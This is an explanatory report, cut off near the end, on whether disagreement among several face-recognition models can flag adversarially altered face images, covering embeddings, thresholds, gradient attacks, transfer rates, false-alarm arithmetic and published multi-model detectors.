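# Whether disagreement among several face-recognition models can detect adversarial face inputs

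## How face recognition works and how a face image can be altered to fool it

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images. People use it to unlock their phones, and border agencies use it to check travellers against passport photographs and watch lists. Nearly all current systems rely on a neural network that turns a face image into a list of numbers. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can cause neural networks to make errors. A face image changed in this way is called an adversarial face. It looks to a person like an ordinary photograph of its subject, but the network matches it to someone else or fails to match it to the right person.

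One proposed defence is to run several face-recognition models on the same image and treat disagreement among them as a sign of tampering. Whether that can work depends on how a single model reaches its decision and how an attacker changes that decision.

### From photograph to decision

A face-recognition system first detects the face and locates landmarks on it, usually the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these landmarks fall in roughly the same positions in every image. A neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that represents the face, and the system compares this embedding with a stored one. In *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Mahmoudifar (2026) built such a system from publicly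 available components, using crops of 160 by 160 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers.

The individual numbers have no readable meaning such as "wide nose". What counts is the direction of the whole list, pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows, a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Among 400 unaltered image pairs that Mahmoudifar's system judged correctly, pairs showing the same person averaged 0.607, an angle of about 53 degrees, and pairs showing different people averaged −0.009, almost exactly a right angle. The system counts a pair as a match when its score reaches a threshold. Some papers use the squared distance between the arrow tips instead. For arrows of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, where s is the score, so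 either number can be calculated from the other.

Systems use this comparison for either verification or identification. In verification, the system compares the new face with one stored image to check whether the person is who they claim to be. In identification, it compares the new face with a whole gallery of stored faces and returns the best match, if any is good enough. False matches are more likely in identification because each search involves many comparisons. If a model wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a thousand, and the comparisons are independent, someone who is not in a gallery of 1,000 people has about a 63% chance of matching at least one person in it.

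### Setting the threshold

With a higher threshold, a model rejects more strangers but also more rightful users. The false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs that the model wrongly accepts at a given threshold, and the true accept rate is the share of same-person pairs that it accepts. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) defines both rates this way but calls the second the validation rate.

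An operator sets the threshold by choosing a tolerable false accept rate, scoring many pairs of photographs known to show different people, and picking the score that only that share of the pairs exceeds. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) did this for ArcFace, a widely used model, on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. Those photographs form about 87 million pairs of different people. A false accept rate of 0.1% gave a threshold of 0.36, an angle of 69 degrees. At that threshold, roughly 87,000 of the different-person pairs would pass as matches, along with 99.82% of the same-person pairs.

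The 0.36 threshold is specific to one trained copy of ArcFace and one set of photographs. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019), which shares two authors with the FaceGuard paper, gives 0.28 for ArcFace at the same rate on the same photographs, presumably because it used another trained copy or cropped the faces differently. Mahmoudifar's threshold of 0.227 is not comparable with either because it is set where false accepts and false rejections are equally common, at about 8% each, which is far too lax for a lock.

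### What makes one model different from another

Face-recognition models differ in their backbone, training loss, training data and image preparation. The backbone is the network architecture that computes the embedding, and backbones vary widely in size. The training loss is the formula that measures the network's errors during training, and it has the most influence on how the embeddings are distributed.

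Google trained its FaceNet model on triplets, each consisting of an anchor photograph, a second photograph of the same person, and a photograph of somebody else. The triplet loss is zero only when the squared distance from the anchor to the other person's photograph is at least 0.2 greater than that from the anchor to the second photograph of the same person.

ArcFace and CosFace learn by classification. During training, their last layer holds one direction for each person in the training set, and the network has to place each photograph's embedding near the direction for that person. Both losses make this task harder. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between the embedding and the correct direction before scoring it. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine of that angle. The network can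 make up for the penalty only by packing each person's photographs more tightly together and further from everybody else's. After training, the system discards the last layer and keeps only the part that computes embeddings. Deng and colleagues write both losses as settings of a single formula, cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃, where θ is the angle, so two models with different names may have learned from very similar objectives.

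Training sets range from CASIA-WebFace, with half a million images of about 10,000 people, to the 100 to 200 million images that Schroff and colleagues used to train FaceNet. ArcFace takes aligned face crops of 112 by 112 pixels, while the original FaceNet took tight crops of various sizes with no alignment beyond shifting and scaling.

These choices give each model its own scale of scores. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 openly described models and two commercial services, setting each one's threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on LFW. The table shows five of the models, with their thresholds converted from squared distance to cosine.

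| Model | Backbone | Training loss | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on LFW | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | InceptionResNet | triplet | 27.9 | 99.2% | 0.42 |
| ArcFace | IR-SE50 | ArcFace | 43.8 | 99.5% | 0.28 |
| CosFace | Sphere20 | CosFace | 22.7 | 98.7% | 0.25 |
| MobileFace | MobileFaceNet | CosFace | 1.2 | 99.5% | 0.21 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | CosFace | 3.8 | 99.4% | 0.16 |

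A score of 0.35 is a match for this copy of ArcFace but a non-match for this copy of FaceNet. The raw embeddings are even less comparable, because two models' embeddings of the same face have no fixed relation unless someone trains the models to be compatible, as Schroff and colleagues did with different versions of FaceNet. A defence that uses several models therefore needs separate stored embeddings and a separate threshold for each one.

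### Impersonation and evasion

Attacks on these systems have two aims. In impersonation, the attacker wants the model to accept one person as a specific other person, for instance to open that person's account. In evasion, the attacker wants the model not to match a person to their own stored image, for instance to get past a watch list. Many papers call evasion "dodging" or "obfuscation", and *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) uses "evasion" for any attack on a model that has finished training.

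Yang and colleagues state impersonation and evasion as the same optimisation problem with the sign reversed. To impersonate someone, the attacker looks for the altered image whose embedding is closest to that of the target's stored photograph. To evade recognition, the attacker looks for the one whose embedding is furthest from that of the attacker's own stored photograph. In both cases the altered image must stay within a distance ε of the original. Without this limit, the attacker could impersonate the target by submitting a photograph of them. The most common version of the limit prevents any pixel value from changing by more than ε, while another caps the combined size of all the changes.

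How well an attacker can solve the problem depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and parameters, and can compute exactly how the score responds to any change in the image. A black-box attacker has neither, but some black-box attacks query the target system repeatedly and learn from its answers. Deb, Zhang and Jain note that one such method needs at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic face, and that most commercial systems allow only a few at a time.

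### How gradient methods move an embedding

Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which also guides a network's training. In training, the gradient shows how the error would change with each of the network's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the similarity score would change with each pixel value.

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In a single step, it moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε, whichever direction pushes the score the way the attacker wants. They argue that this works because neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, so many tiny effects add up. For example, a 160-by-160-pixel colour crop of a face holds 76,800 values. If each change shifts the score by an average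 of three millionths, all in the same direction, the score moves by 0.23.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the image back within the limit if a step exceeds it. Because the gradient changes as the image is altered, PGD usually finds a more effective alteration than FGSM within the same limit.

Mahmoudifar tested both attacks on the 400 pairs described above, half of them same-person pairs and half different-person pairs. With the threshold at 0.227, the average different-person score has to rise by 0.236 (from −0.009) before the system accepts the pair, and the average same-person score has to fall by 0.380 (from 0.607) before the system rejects it. The largest limit in the thesis, ε = 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1, allows each pixel value to change by at most about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary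 image. Within that limit, PGD pushed 82.5% of the different-person pairs over the threshold and 49.5% of the same-person pairs under it, compared with 72.0% and 39.5% for FGSM. Mahmoudifar applied the changes to crops that the software had already aligned, so the results cover the embedding and comparison but not face detection.

Impersonation came out easier than evasion, although most of the literature reports the opposite. Mahmoudifar suggests that this is because same-person pairs score further above the threshold than different-person pairs score below it, and the averages support this. The difference is largely due to the lax threshold. If the same system had used 0.36, the average different-person score would have had to rise by 0.369 to reach the threshold, and the average same-person score would have had to fall by only 0.247. *AdvFaces* reports the usual pattern at a false accept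 rate of 0.1%, with its attack evading ArcFace in 64.5% of comparisons and achieving impersonation in 24.3%.

Average similarity scores can also overstate an attack's success. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports an impersonation attack that uses a visible patch rather than a faint change across the whole image. On FaceNet, the patch raised the mean similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, yet only 27% of attempts crossed the threshold. Similarity to the wearer's own identity fell only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.69, so an embedding can move much closer to the target while staying near where it started.

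### Surrogate models and transfer

Attackers rarely have white-box access to the model in a working phone or border gate, so they usually build the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model that they do have. Surrogates are easy to get because Deng and colleagues, among others, have published their trained models. The attack depends on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one model to fool others. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images built on one model that also fool a second. Vakhshiteh and colleagues describe transfer as easier between models that share an architecture but differ in training data, and harder between models with different architectures.

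An attack that works very well against its surrogate can transfer poorly to other models. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest in attacking image classifiers, the team that won both attack tracks explains that plain step-by-step methods follow the surrogate's gradient greedily and end up with solutions that suit only that model. The team added momentum, so that each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, which steadies the path. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) compares the surrogates to training data and transfer to performance on new examples. On this view, PGD overfits, momentum helps for the same reason it helps in training a network, and using more than one surrogate helps in the way that more training data does.

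Current attacks on face models are built and tested this way. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation method based on an image generator, tunes each face on three models and then tests it on another model not used in the tuning. Before any alteration, the models already accepted an average of 4.3% of the source faces as the target, and 13.6% in one case. Any transfer rate for impersonation therefore needs to be compared with the rate at which the second model accepts unaltered source faces as the target.

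An altered image that fools one face-recognition model may not fool another, and a defender could use that disagreement to detect the attack. The PGD images in *AdvFaces* evaded FaceNet in 99.7% of comparisons and one commercial system in 1.5%, so a defender running both would have seen them disagree almost every time. The images from the paper's own method evaded the same two systems in 99.7% and 60.7% of comparisons, so both would have given the same wrong answer in most cases. Detection therefore depends on how often a second model returns a different decision on an image that fools the first.

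## A disagreement detector worked through with three models

A hypothetical detector runs three face-recognition models, A, B and C, on every image. Each model has its own stored embedding of every enrolled person and its own match threshold. The operator has set the thresholds so that all three models have the same false accept rate, say 0.0001, which means that each wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. An attacker then submits an adversarial face that fools A. The detector works if B or C usually gives a different answer from A on such faces, and if the three models rarely disagree about honest users.

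### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is whether the models' decisions conflict. Three models can return eight combinations of accept and reject, and the detector flags the six that are not unanimous. This takes no calibration beyond the thresholds, but it ignores how close each model came to the opposite decision. For example, if a face passes A's threshold by a wide margin and barely passes the other two, the detector still treats the models as in complete agreement.

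Comparing the scores would use that information, but each model has its own scale, and the scales can differ far more than those of ArcFace and FaceNet. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four algorithms' scores for the same two photographs of John Lennon. Two recent algorithms scored the pair 6803.72 and 0.4118, both strong matches that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach. An algorithm from 2014 scored it 0.562, which was a failed match because about one pair of strangers in 500 scores as high on that algorithm.

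The remedy is to convert each score to that model's own false accept rate:

r = −log₁₀ F(s)

Here F(s) is the share of different-person pairs that score s or higher on a given model, so r = 4 means that one in 10,000 such pairs scores at least that high. The score spread is the largest of the three r values minus the smallest. Some commercial software already reports scores this way. According to Aware's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a threshold of 4.0 on its matcher gives an expected false match rate of 0.01%.

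*HYDRO* (2026), which proposes a way to remove identity from face images, lists thresholds for five models at three false accept rates. The table shows them converted to cosines, with FaceNet's figures treated as plain distances between embeddings of length 1. AdaFace and ElasticFace are newer than ArcFace and use losses from the same family.

| Model | Score at 1 in 1,000 (r = 3) | Score at 1 in 10,000 (r = 4) | Score at 1 in 100,000 (r = 5) |
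|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| ArcFace | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| AdaFace | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| ElasticFace | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| FaceNet | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Scores of 0.40 from CosFace, 0.38 from ArcFace and 0.30 from AdaFace all convert to r = 5, so the spread is zero even though the raw scores differ. If all three models returned 0.30, the raw scores would match, but AdaFace would be at r = 5 and ArcFace slightly below 4.

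The conversion is accurate only if the calibration is. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that papers on altering one's own photographs to prevent face recognition from matching them had been copying the same four thresholds from one another since 2021. On aligned face crops, these thresholds give a false accept rate close to the intended 1%, but on whole photographs, which many of the papers used, the rate is 2.3% to 5.4%. A defender therefore has to calibrate each model on images that have been detected, aligned and cropped in the same way as the live ones.

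Very low rates are also hard to measure. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, set thresholds for four commercial algorithms at rates down to one in a million. Their filtered set contained about nine million comparisons, or a little over two million per algorithm, so only two or three pairs determine the threshold at one in a million. It makes sense to cap r at 6 with a calibration set of that size. Otherwise, two models that both match a face very strongly could appear to differ by several units.

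Another option is to convert each score to a likelihood ratio, which compares how often same-person pairs and different-person pairs produce that score. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) uses this method to combine systems that recognise the area around the eye. The likelihood ratio reflects how a model scores same-person pairs, which the false accept rate does not, but the operator then needs plenty of those pairs for calibration too.

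The remaining measure, the embedding distance, compares the models' embeddings of the new image. Two models' raw embeddings have no fixed relation, because rotating all of a model's embeddings together leaves every cosine between them unchanged. The detector therefore first has to map A's space onto B's with a matrix M fitted to both models' embeddings of the same ordinary photographs, as *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) did. It then measures the distance between M·a and b, where a and b are the two models' embeddings of the new image, and flags the image if that distance is larger than usual for non-adversarial images. Unlike the other two measures, this one needs no stored photograph, so an operator could also use it to check an image at enrolment.

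The operator chooses a cut-off for the score spread and another for the embedding distance, and can adjust each to trade missed attacks against false alarms. A decision conflict has no cut-off to adjust once the models' thresholds are set, which makes its error rates easier to bound.

### How many attacks pass

Let b be the share of the images fooling A that also fool B, and c the corresponding share for C. An attack passes the detector only if it fools both. The share m that passes cannot be larger than b or c, since every image that fools both models fools each of them. B exposes a share 1 − b of the images and C exposes 1 − c. Even if they never expose the same image, together they expose at most (1 − b) + (1 − c), which leaves at least b + c − 1. So:

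max(0, b + c − 1) ≤ m ≤ min(b, c)

| Transfer rates | Lowest possible miss rate | Miss rate if B and C err independently | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = c = 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| b = c = 0.9 | 80% | 81% | 90% |

With transfer rates of 0.4, the two extra models could catch every attack or do no better than one extra model. With transfer rates of 0.9, between 80% and 90% of the attacks fool both extra models, depending on how much the models' errors overlap. The range is also narrow when only one of the rates is close to 1. For example, the *AdvFaces* evasion rates of 99.7% and 60.7% mean that between 60.4% and 60.7% of the images must have evaded both systems.

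Images that fool B seem more likely than others to fool C, because some attackers already resemble their targets and some perturbations are stronger than others, and either would help against both models. Multiplying b by c would therefore probably underestimate the miss rate. If 80% of the images that fool B also fool C, the miss rate at b = c = 0.4 is 32%, twice the 16% that multiplying gives.

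Face-recognition models can make strongly correlated mistakes even on unaltered images. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tested ten copies of AdaFace that differ only in their random starting weights. The copies searched a gallery of 12,926 people for faces that were not in it, so every match they returned was wrong. On good photographs, two copies returned the same wrong person in about 35% of searches, four copies did so in 14.5%, and all ten in 5.7%. If each further copy had agreed with the first independently, 35% of the time, all ten would have agreed in about one search in 12,000. Near-identical models are an extreme case, and these figures don't measure how often attacks transfer between models. But the pattern would carry over to any attack that makes a face resemble the target in ways all the models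 pick up.

Adding more models has the same limitation. If ten extra models each have a transfer rate of 0.9, the miss rate under independence falls to 35% and the lower bound falls to zero, but the upper bound stays at 90%. An attacker who uses a surrogate outside the detector has a harder task, because the image also has to transfer to A, but the same kind of bound applies with A's transfer rate included.

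The rates also depend on how each model's images are prepared. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that shifting the sampling grid by half a pixel, with the crop and scale unchanged, lowered the success rate of a momentum attack by up to 55.5 percentage points. A defender therefore needs values of b and c for the complete system, including the cropping software.

### How often honest users set it off

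The clean disagreement rate can be bounded in much the same way. Suppose that A accepts a share t₁ of genuine pairs and B accepts t₂. If the two rates differ, the models must conflict on at least the difference. And they can conflict only on a pair that at least one of them rejects, so the conflicts cannot exceed the two reject rates added together:

|t₁ − t₂| ≤ d ≤ (1 − t₁) + (1 − t₂)

McNeely-White and colleagues measured true accept rates for ten models on IJB-C, a demanding public test set of photographs and video frames. Two pairs of these models make a useful contrast. The dissimilar pair is a ResNet-100 trained with the ArcFace loss and an Inception-ResNet trained with a different loss on different photographs. The similar pair is two ResNet-100s trained on the same photographs, one of them with a loss computed over only a random tenth of the identities at a time.

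| Pair | False accept rate | True accept rates | Least possible conflict | Most possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | 0.01 | 0.984 and 0.967 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Dissimilar | 0.0001 | 0.963 and 0.808 | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Dissimilar | 0.000001 | 0.898 and 0.518 | 38.0% | 58.4% |
| Similar | 0.01 | 0.988 and 0.987 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Similar | 0.0001 | 0.973 and 0.974 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Similar | 0.000001 | 0.912 and 0.872 | 4.0% | 21.6% |

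At a false accept rate of 0.0001, the dissimilar pair would flag at least 15.5% of genuine users. A third model cannot lower that share, and adding the first model of the similar pair (true accept rate 0.973) raises the minimum to 16.5%, which is the gap between the best and worst of the three, and the maximum to 25.6%. Strangers cause few disagreements by comparison, since three models that each accept one in 10,000 can disagree on at most three in 10,000.

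Faces in IJB-C are harder to recognize than those in typical phone-unlock images, so these rates would be too pessimistic for a cooperative user facing a good camera. Agreement between models depends heavily on image quality. When Pangelinan and colleagues searched for people who were in the gallery, two copies of AdaFace returned the same person almost 100% of the time on mugshot-quality photographs. Agreement fell to 88.7% on photographs reduced to 18 by 18 pixels and enlarged again, and to 51.9% at 14 by 14 pixels. The two copies had the same architecture, training data and loss, and no attacker was involved. A disagreement rate measured on good photographs without an attack is therefore of little use for predicting the rate with a poor camera.

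The two sets of bounds favor different choices of models. A defender wants models between which attacks transfer poorly, which suggests choosing ones that differ in backbone, training data and loss. But such models may also disagree on honest photographs. Independent errors on adversarial faces would reduce the miss rate at b = c = 0.4 to 16%, but independent errors on genuine pairs would make the dissimilar pair of models disagree on 21.5% of them, close to the maximum. Ideally, the models would fail on the same blurred photographs but on different adversarial ones.

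Still, much of the floor for the dissimilar pair comes from one model being weaker rather than from its different design. Two models of equal accuracy have a floor of zero, whatever their design. Equal accuracy also does not guarantee similar embeddings. In the similar pair, the embeddings of the model trained on a tenth of the identities at a time were harder to map onto those of some other models. The Lennon photographs show how a weak model can widen the score spread on an honest pair. Both modern algorithms give that pair an r above 6, while another 2014 algorithm, on which 48% of stranger pairs score as high, gives it r = 0.3.

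An operator who has to use a weak second model can give it a looser threshold. Suppose the stronger model of the dissimilar pair keeps its threshold at a false accept rate of 0.0001, the weaker model's threshold is set at 0.01, and the system raises an alarm only when the stronger model accepts a face and the weaker one rejects it. The weaker model rejects 3.3% of genuine pairs at that setting, so false alarms cannot exceed 3.3% of genuine pairs, compared with at least 15.5% before. But an attack then needs a lower score from the weaker model to succeed, which raises the transfer rate.

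### A million comparisons

Attacks are rare in most places that use face recognition, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches most attacks. Suppose that a million comparisons include ten adversarial faces that fool A, and that the clean disagreement rate is 1%, well below the floor for the dissimilar pair. The clean comparisons produce about 10,000 alarms. With b = c = 0.4 and independent errors, the detector catches 8.4 of the ten attacks on average, so about one alarm in 1,190 is real. If it caught all ten, one in 1,001 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that caught every attack would still need a clean disagreement rate of one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the floor for the similar pair.

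The guess of ten attacks in a million is higher than the rate at which US border officials have found impostors of any kind. Federal News Network reports that officials had processed 223 million travellers with face recognition and found more than 1,600 impostors, about seven per million. An audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), covers 51.1 million air travellers between May 2019 and September 2021. Officers sent about 23,000 of them for further inspection because their faces did not match their documents, and identified 39 impostors. That is one impostor for every 590 referrals, even though officers referred only 0.045% of travellers. A detector with a 1% clean disagreement rate would have sent about 511,000 people to inspection. The audit could not count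 impostors whom the system or the officers missed, so the true number may be higher.

A person has to review the alarms. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) works through the same problem for network intrusion alarms, using a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, 10,000 alarms would take about 830 hours. Comparing two faces is quicker. Most of the 801 untrained volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues finished 12 pairs within ten minutes, and at that pace 10,000 alarms would take about 140 hours.

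However, the volunteers accepted only 67% of the genuine pairs and wrongly accepted between 8.5% and 21% of the different-person pairs, with the highest error rate on the pairs that the algorithms scored as most alike. If reviewers did as badly on the 10,000 alarms, they would turn away about 3,300 honest people. The comparison is harsh because Edakoth and colleagues picked the hardest pairs in their collection, counted "not sure" as "different", and showed each volunteer three times as many different-person pairs as genuine ones. Reviewers should also find a faint impersonation attack easier than a natural lookalike, since the altered picture still looks like the attacker to a person.

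### Refusing, flagging and the case of evasion

The simplest way to avoid all this reviewing is to refuse anyone on whom the models disagree. In verification, the system already refuses anyone all three models reject, so the detector becomes a rule that all three must accept. The same people get in whether or not a disagreement is treated as a sign of tampering.

If all three models above had to accept a pair, the system would admit between 74.4% and 80.8% of genuine pairs, given the models' true accept rates of 0.963, 0.973 and 0.808. It would also accept fewer strangers than any single model, so the operator could loosen all three thresholds to accept some of the genuine users it would otherwise reject. A fair test would therefore compare the disagreement detector with a system that has the same overall false accept rate, such as one good model with a stricter threshold, rather than with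 model A at its original threshold.

Pangelinan and colleagues tested a unanimity rule for identification that accepts a result only if all ten copies of AdaFace return the same person. On the most degraded photographs, with one stored image per person, the rule accepted 27.7% of enrolled people, while a score threshold retuned for that image quality accepted 63.2%. However, at least 97% of the results the rule accepted were correct across their galleries, compared with 66% to 84% for the threshold on the same poor images. On good photographs the threshold did better, wrongly accepting about 0.5% of people who were not enrolled, compared with 5.7% for the unanimity rule. The rule uses only the top-ranked person and not the score, so it does not distinguish a weak resemblance from a strong match.

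A majority vote rejects fewer honest users but is much weaker against attacks. Once A is fooled, the attacker needs to fool only one of the other two models. At transfer rates of 0.4, between 40% and 80% of attacks succeed, and 64% do if the errors are independent.

Flagging a disagreement differs from requiring unanimity only if the operator sometimes responds with something other than refusal. The obvious response is to take a second photograph, since bad lighting or a turned head may not recur. If the system controls the camera, an attacker also has to fool the models again. An officer can check a passport, or a bank can ask for a second proof of identity. Even when the system refuses entry, the disagreement may be worth recording for a later investigation.

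The rule reverses for evasion attacks on a watch list, where the attacker wants no match. If an alert required all three models to match, the attacker would need to fool only one, so the cautious policy is to raise an alert if any model finds a match. An evasion attack on A then succeeds only if it also evades B and C. The same miss-rate bounds apply, with b and c now the evasion transfer rates.

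False alarms now affect bystanders instead of genuine users. With a watch list of 1,000 people and a false accept rate of 0.0001 per comparison, one model wrongly matches about 9.5% of passers-by to somebody on the list if the comparisons are independent. At least one of three such models could wrongly match up to 28.6%. A stricter threshold lowers these figures but makes evasion easier. Flagging only conflicts would be odd here, because the operator most wants to know about faces that all three models match.

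### Computing cost and provoked alarms

Running three models takes more computation than running one, but not always three times as much. McNeely-White and colleagues list 13.4 billion operations per image for a ResNet-100, 7.2 billion for a ResNet-50 and 1.2 billion for a MobileNetV2. Three ResNet-100s need 40.2 billion operations, while one of each model needs 21.8 billion. But the mixed set raises more false alarms. The MobileNetV2 model in their tests accepted 76.6% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 0.0001, so pairing it with the model that accepted 96.3% would produce conflicts on at least 19.7% of genuine pairs.

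The system can save computation by running B and C only after A accepts. This works for a door, where all three models must accept and a rejection by A is therefore final. It defeats the purpose on a watch list, because an image that evades A would never reach B and C. Storage is a smaller concern, because three embeddings of 512 numbers each take about 6 kilobytes per person at four bytes per number. However, computing new embeddings when a model changes requires enrolment photographs, so the operator must either keep the originals or ask everyone for new ones.

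An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. Causing a conflict is easier than passing the detector, because the image has to change only one model's decision, and a badly degraded photograph may be enough. If the system only refuses the attempt, the attacker gains little. If it locks an account after several alarms, the attacker can shut out the owner by claiming to be them. If every alarm goes to a person, then at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, 100 such images take up more than eight hours of an analyst's time. Many alarms could also hide a real attack, or lead the operator to raise the cut-off until the detector catches very little. It would help to limit attempts per device and to require other evidence besides alarms before locking an account.

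Some people will set off alarms without trying to attack the system. The privacy tools that Parlayıcı and colleagues studied alter photographs so that face recognition fails to match them, and a person who enrols with such a photograph could trigger a conflict between the models at every later visit. The alarm would correctly indicate an altered image, even though the visitor was who they claimed to be.

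## Published tests of detectors built from several models

A literature search found no direct test of a disagreement detector, which would run several independently trained face models on adversarial faces and ordinary photographs and count how often the models disagree on each. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes detection as training a classifier to tell real images from adversarial ones, and its overview of defences does not mention comparing models. The closest published experiments compare a face model with a modified copy of itself, use several models to recognise pedestrians, or combine classifiers of very small images.

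### Face models checked against modified copies

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI around VGG-Face, a network that identifies the person in a photograph from a fixed list of people. They found the neurons that respond to the eyes, nose and mouth, then made a copy of the network that strengthens those neurons and weakens the others. AmI flags a photograph if the original and the copy name different people. They expected this change to alter answers caused by a perturbation but not correct answers, which depend on visible features. Across seven kinds of attack, AmI caught 94% of the adversarial faces and flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs.

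The detection rates that Tao and colleagues reported did not hold up in later tests. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, measured a detection rate of 0%. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran the original code and detected 19% and 40% of two sets of patch attacks, for which Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. They could match the published figures only by retuning one setting for each attack, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack in advance. At one value of that setting, the detector caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 altered images that had not, because its second model disagreed with the original network about nearly every altered image.

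The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), another two-network detector, has also been tested on faces. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes SID as comparing a network's output with that of a second network of the same structure, which receives the image through a wavelet transform. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023), Wang, Xian and colleagues trained SID on FGSM images and tested it on faces altered to fool ArcFace. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial face as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. On LFW photographs, SID scored 99.7% against FGSM but only 73.7% against PGD. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity portraits, it scored 96.7% against FGSM and 63.4% against PGD.

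Both detectors model the second network closely on the first, so neither result says much about face models with different backbones and training data.

### Several models searching for the same pedestrian

*Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes MEAAD, a detector built from models with different architectures. Person re-identification means finding other pictures of a pedestrian in a gallery of images from several cameras. It resembles face identification more than ordinary image classification does, because the models compare embeddings and are tested on people who do not appear in the training set.

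Each model returns the 15 gallery images most similar to the new picture. MEAAD records how similar each result is to the new picture, how similar the results are to one another, and how often one model's results also appear in the other models' lists. With four models, this gives 540 numbers. A small neural network, trained on clean and altered pictures, uses these numbers to classify the new picture as clean or adversarial. The researchers compared this method with a voting rule that counts only the results common to all the models.

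The table gives accuracies on Market1501, a public set of pedestrian photographs, against an attack that lowers the correct person's rank. Half of the test pictures were clean.

| Detector | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on shared results | 4 | 91.7% |
| Trained on the overlap between models only | 4 | 94.9% |
| Trained on similarities within each model only | 4 | 97.0% |
| Trained on everything available | 1 | 95.2% |
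| Trained on everything | 2 | 97.8% |
| Trained on everything | 3 | 98.4% |
| Trained on everything | 4 | 98.5% |
| Trained on everything, without the attacked model | 3 | 94.2% |

A trained detector using one model outperformed a vote among four, so much of the signal was available from a single model. Still, adding the overlap between models to the other measurements halved the error rate, from 3.0% to 1.5%. Most of the gain from extra models came with the second one, and the fourth added almost nothing.

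The last row shows that leaving out the attacked model, whose results looked most unusual, lowered detection performance by 4.3 points. If an attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model outside the detector, the defender's results may be closer to that row than to the one above it.

These attacks also suit the method because they only move the picture away from the right person, and it tends to end up among pictures of many different people. An impersonation attack moves the picture towards one person, so its results would presumably be more consistent. When Wang and colleagues tried to make every model retrieve the same wrong person, the attack worked on only 6.2% of the pictures, and MEAAD had an accuracy of 88.6% on those.

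A phone or passport gate with one stored photograph has no ranked list to examine. An operator could keep a reference gallery of strangers and compare which of them each model places nearest to the new face, to avoid mapping one model's embeddings onto another's. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, measured disagreement between large general-purpose models this way. They found that it follows patterns in the input and that a small predictor can estimate it from one model's embedding alone. If face models behave similarly, a defender could predict which genuine photographs will cause conflicts and allow for them. Their work aims to find inputs on which a model is unreliable, so a separate test would be needed to show that this disagreement distinguishes adversarial faces from genuine ones.

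### Comparing the answers of two classifiers

The other tests use image classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Both sets have ten classes, and a classifier gives each class a probability.

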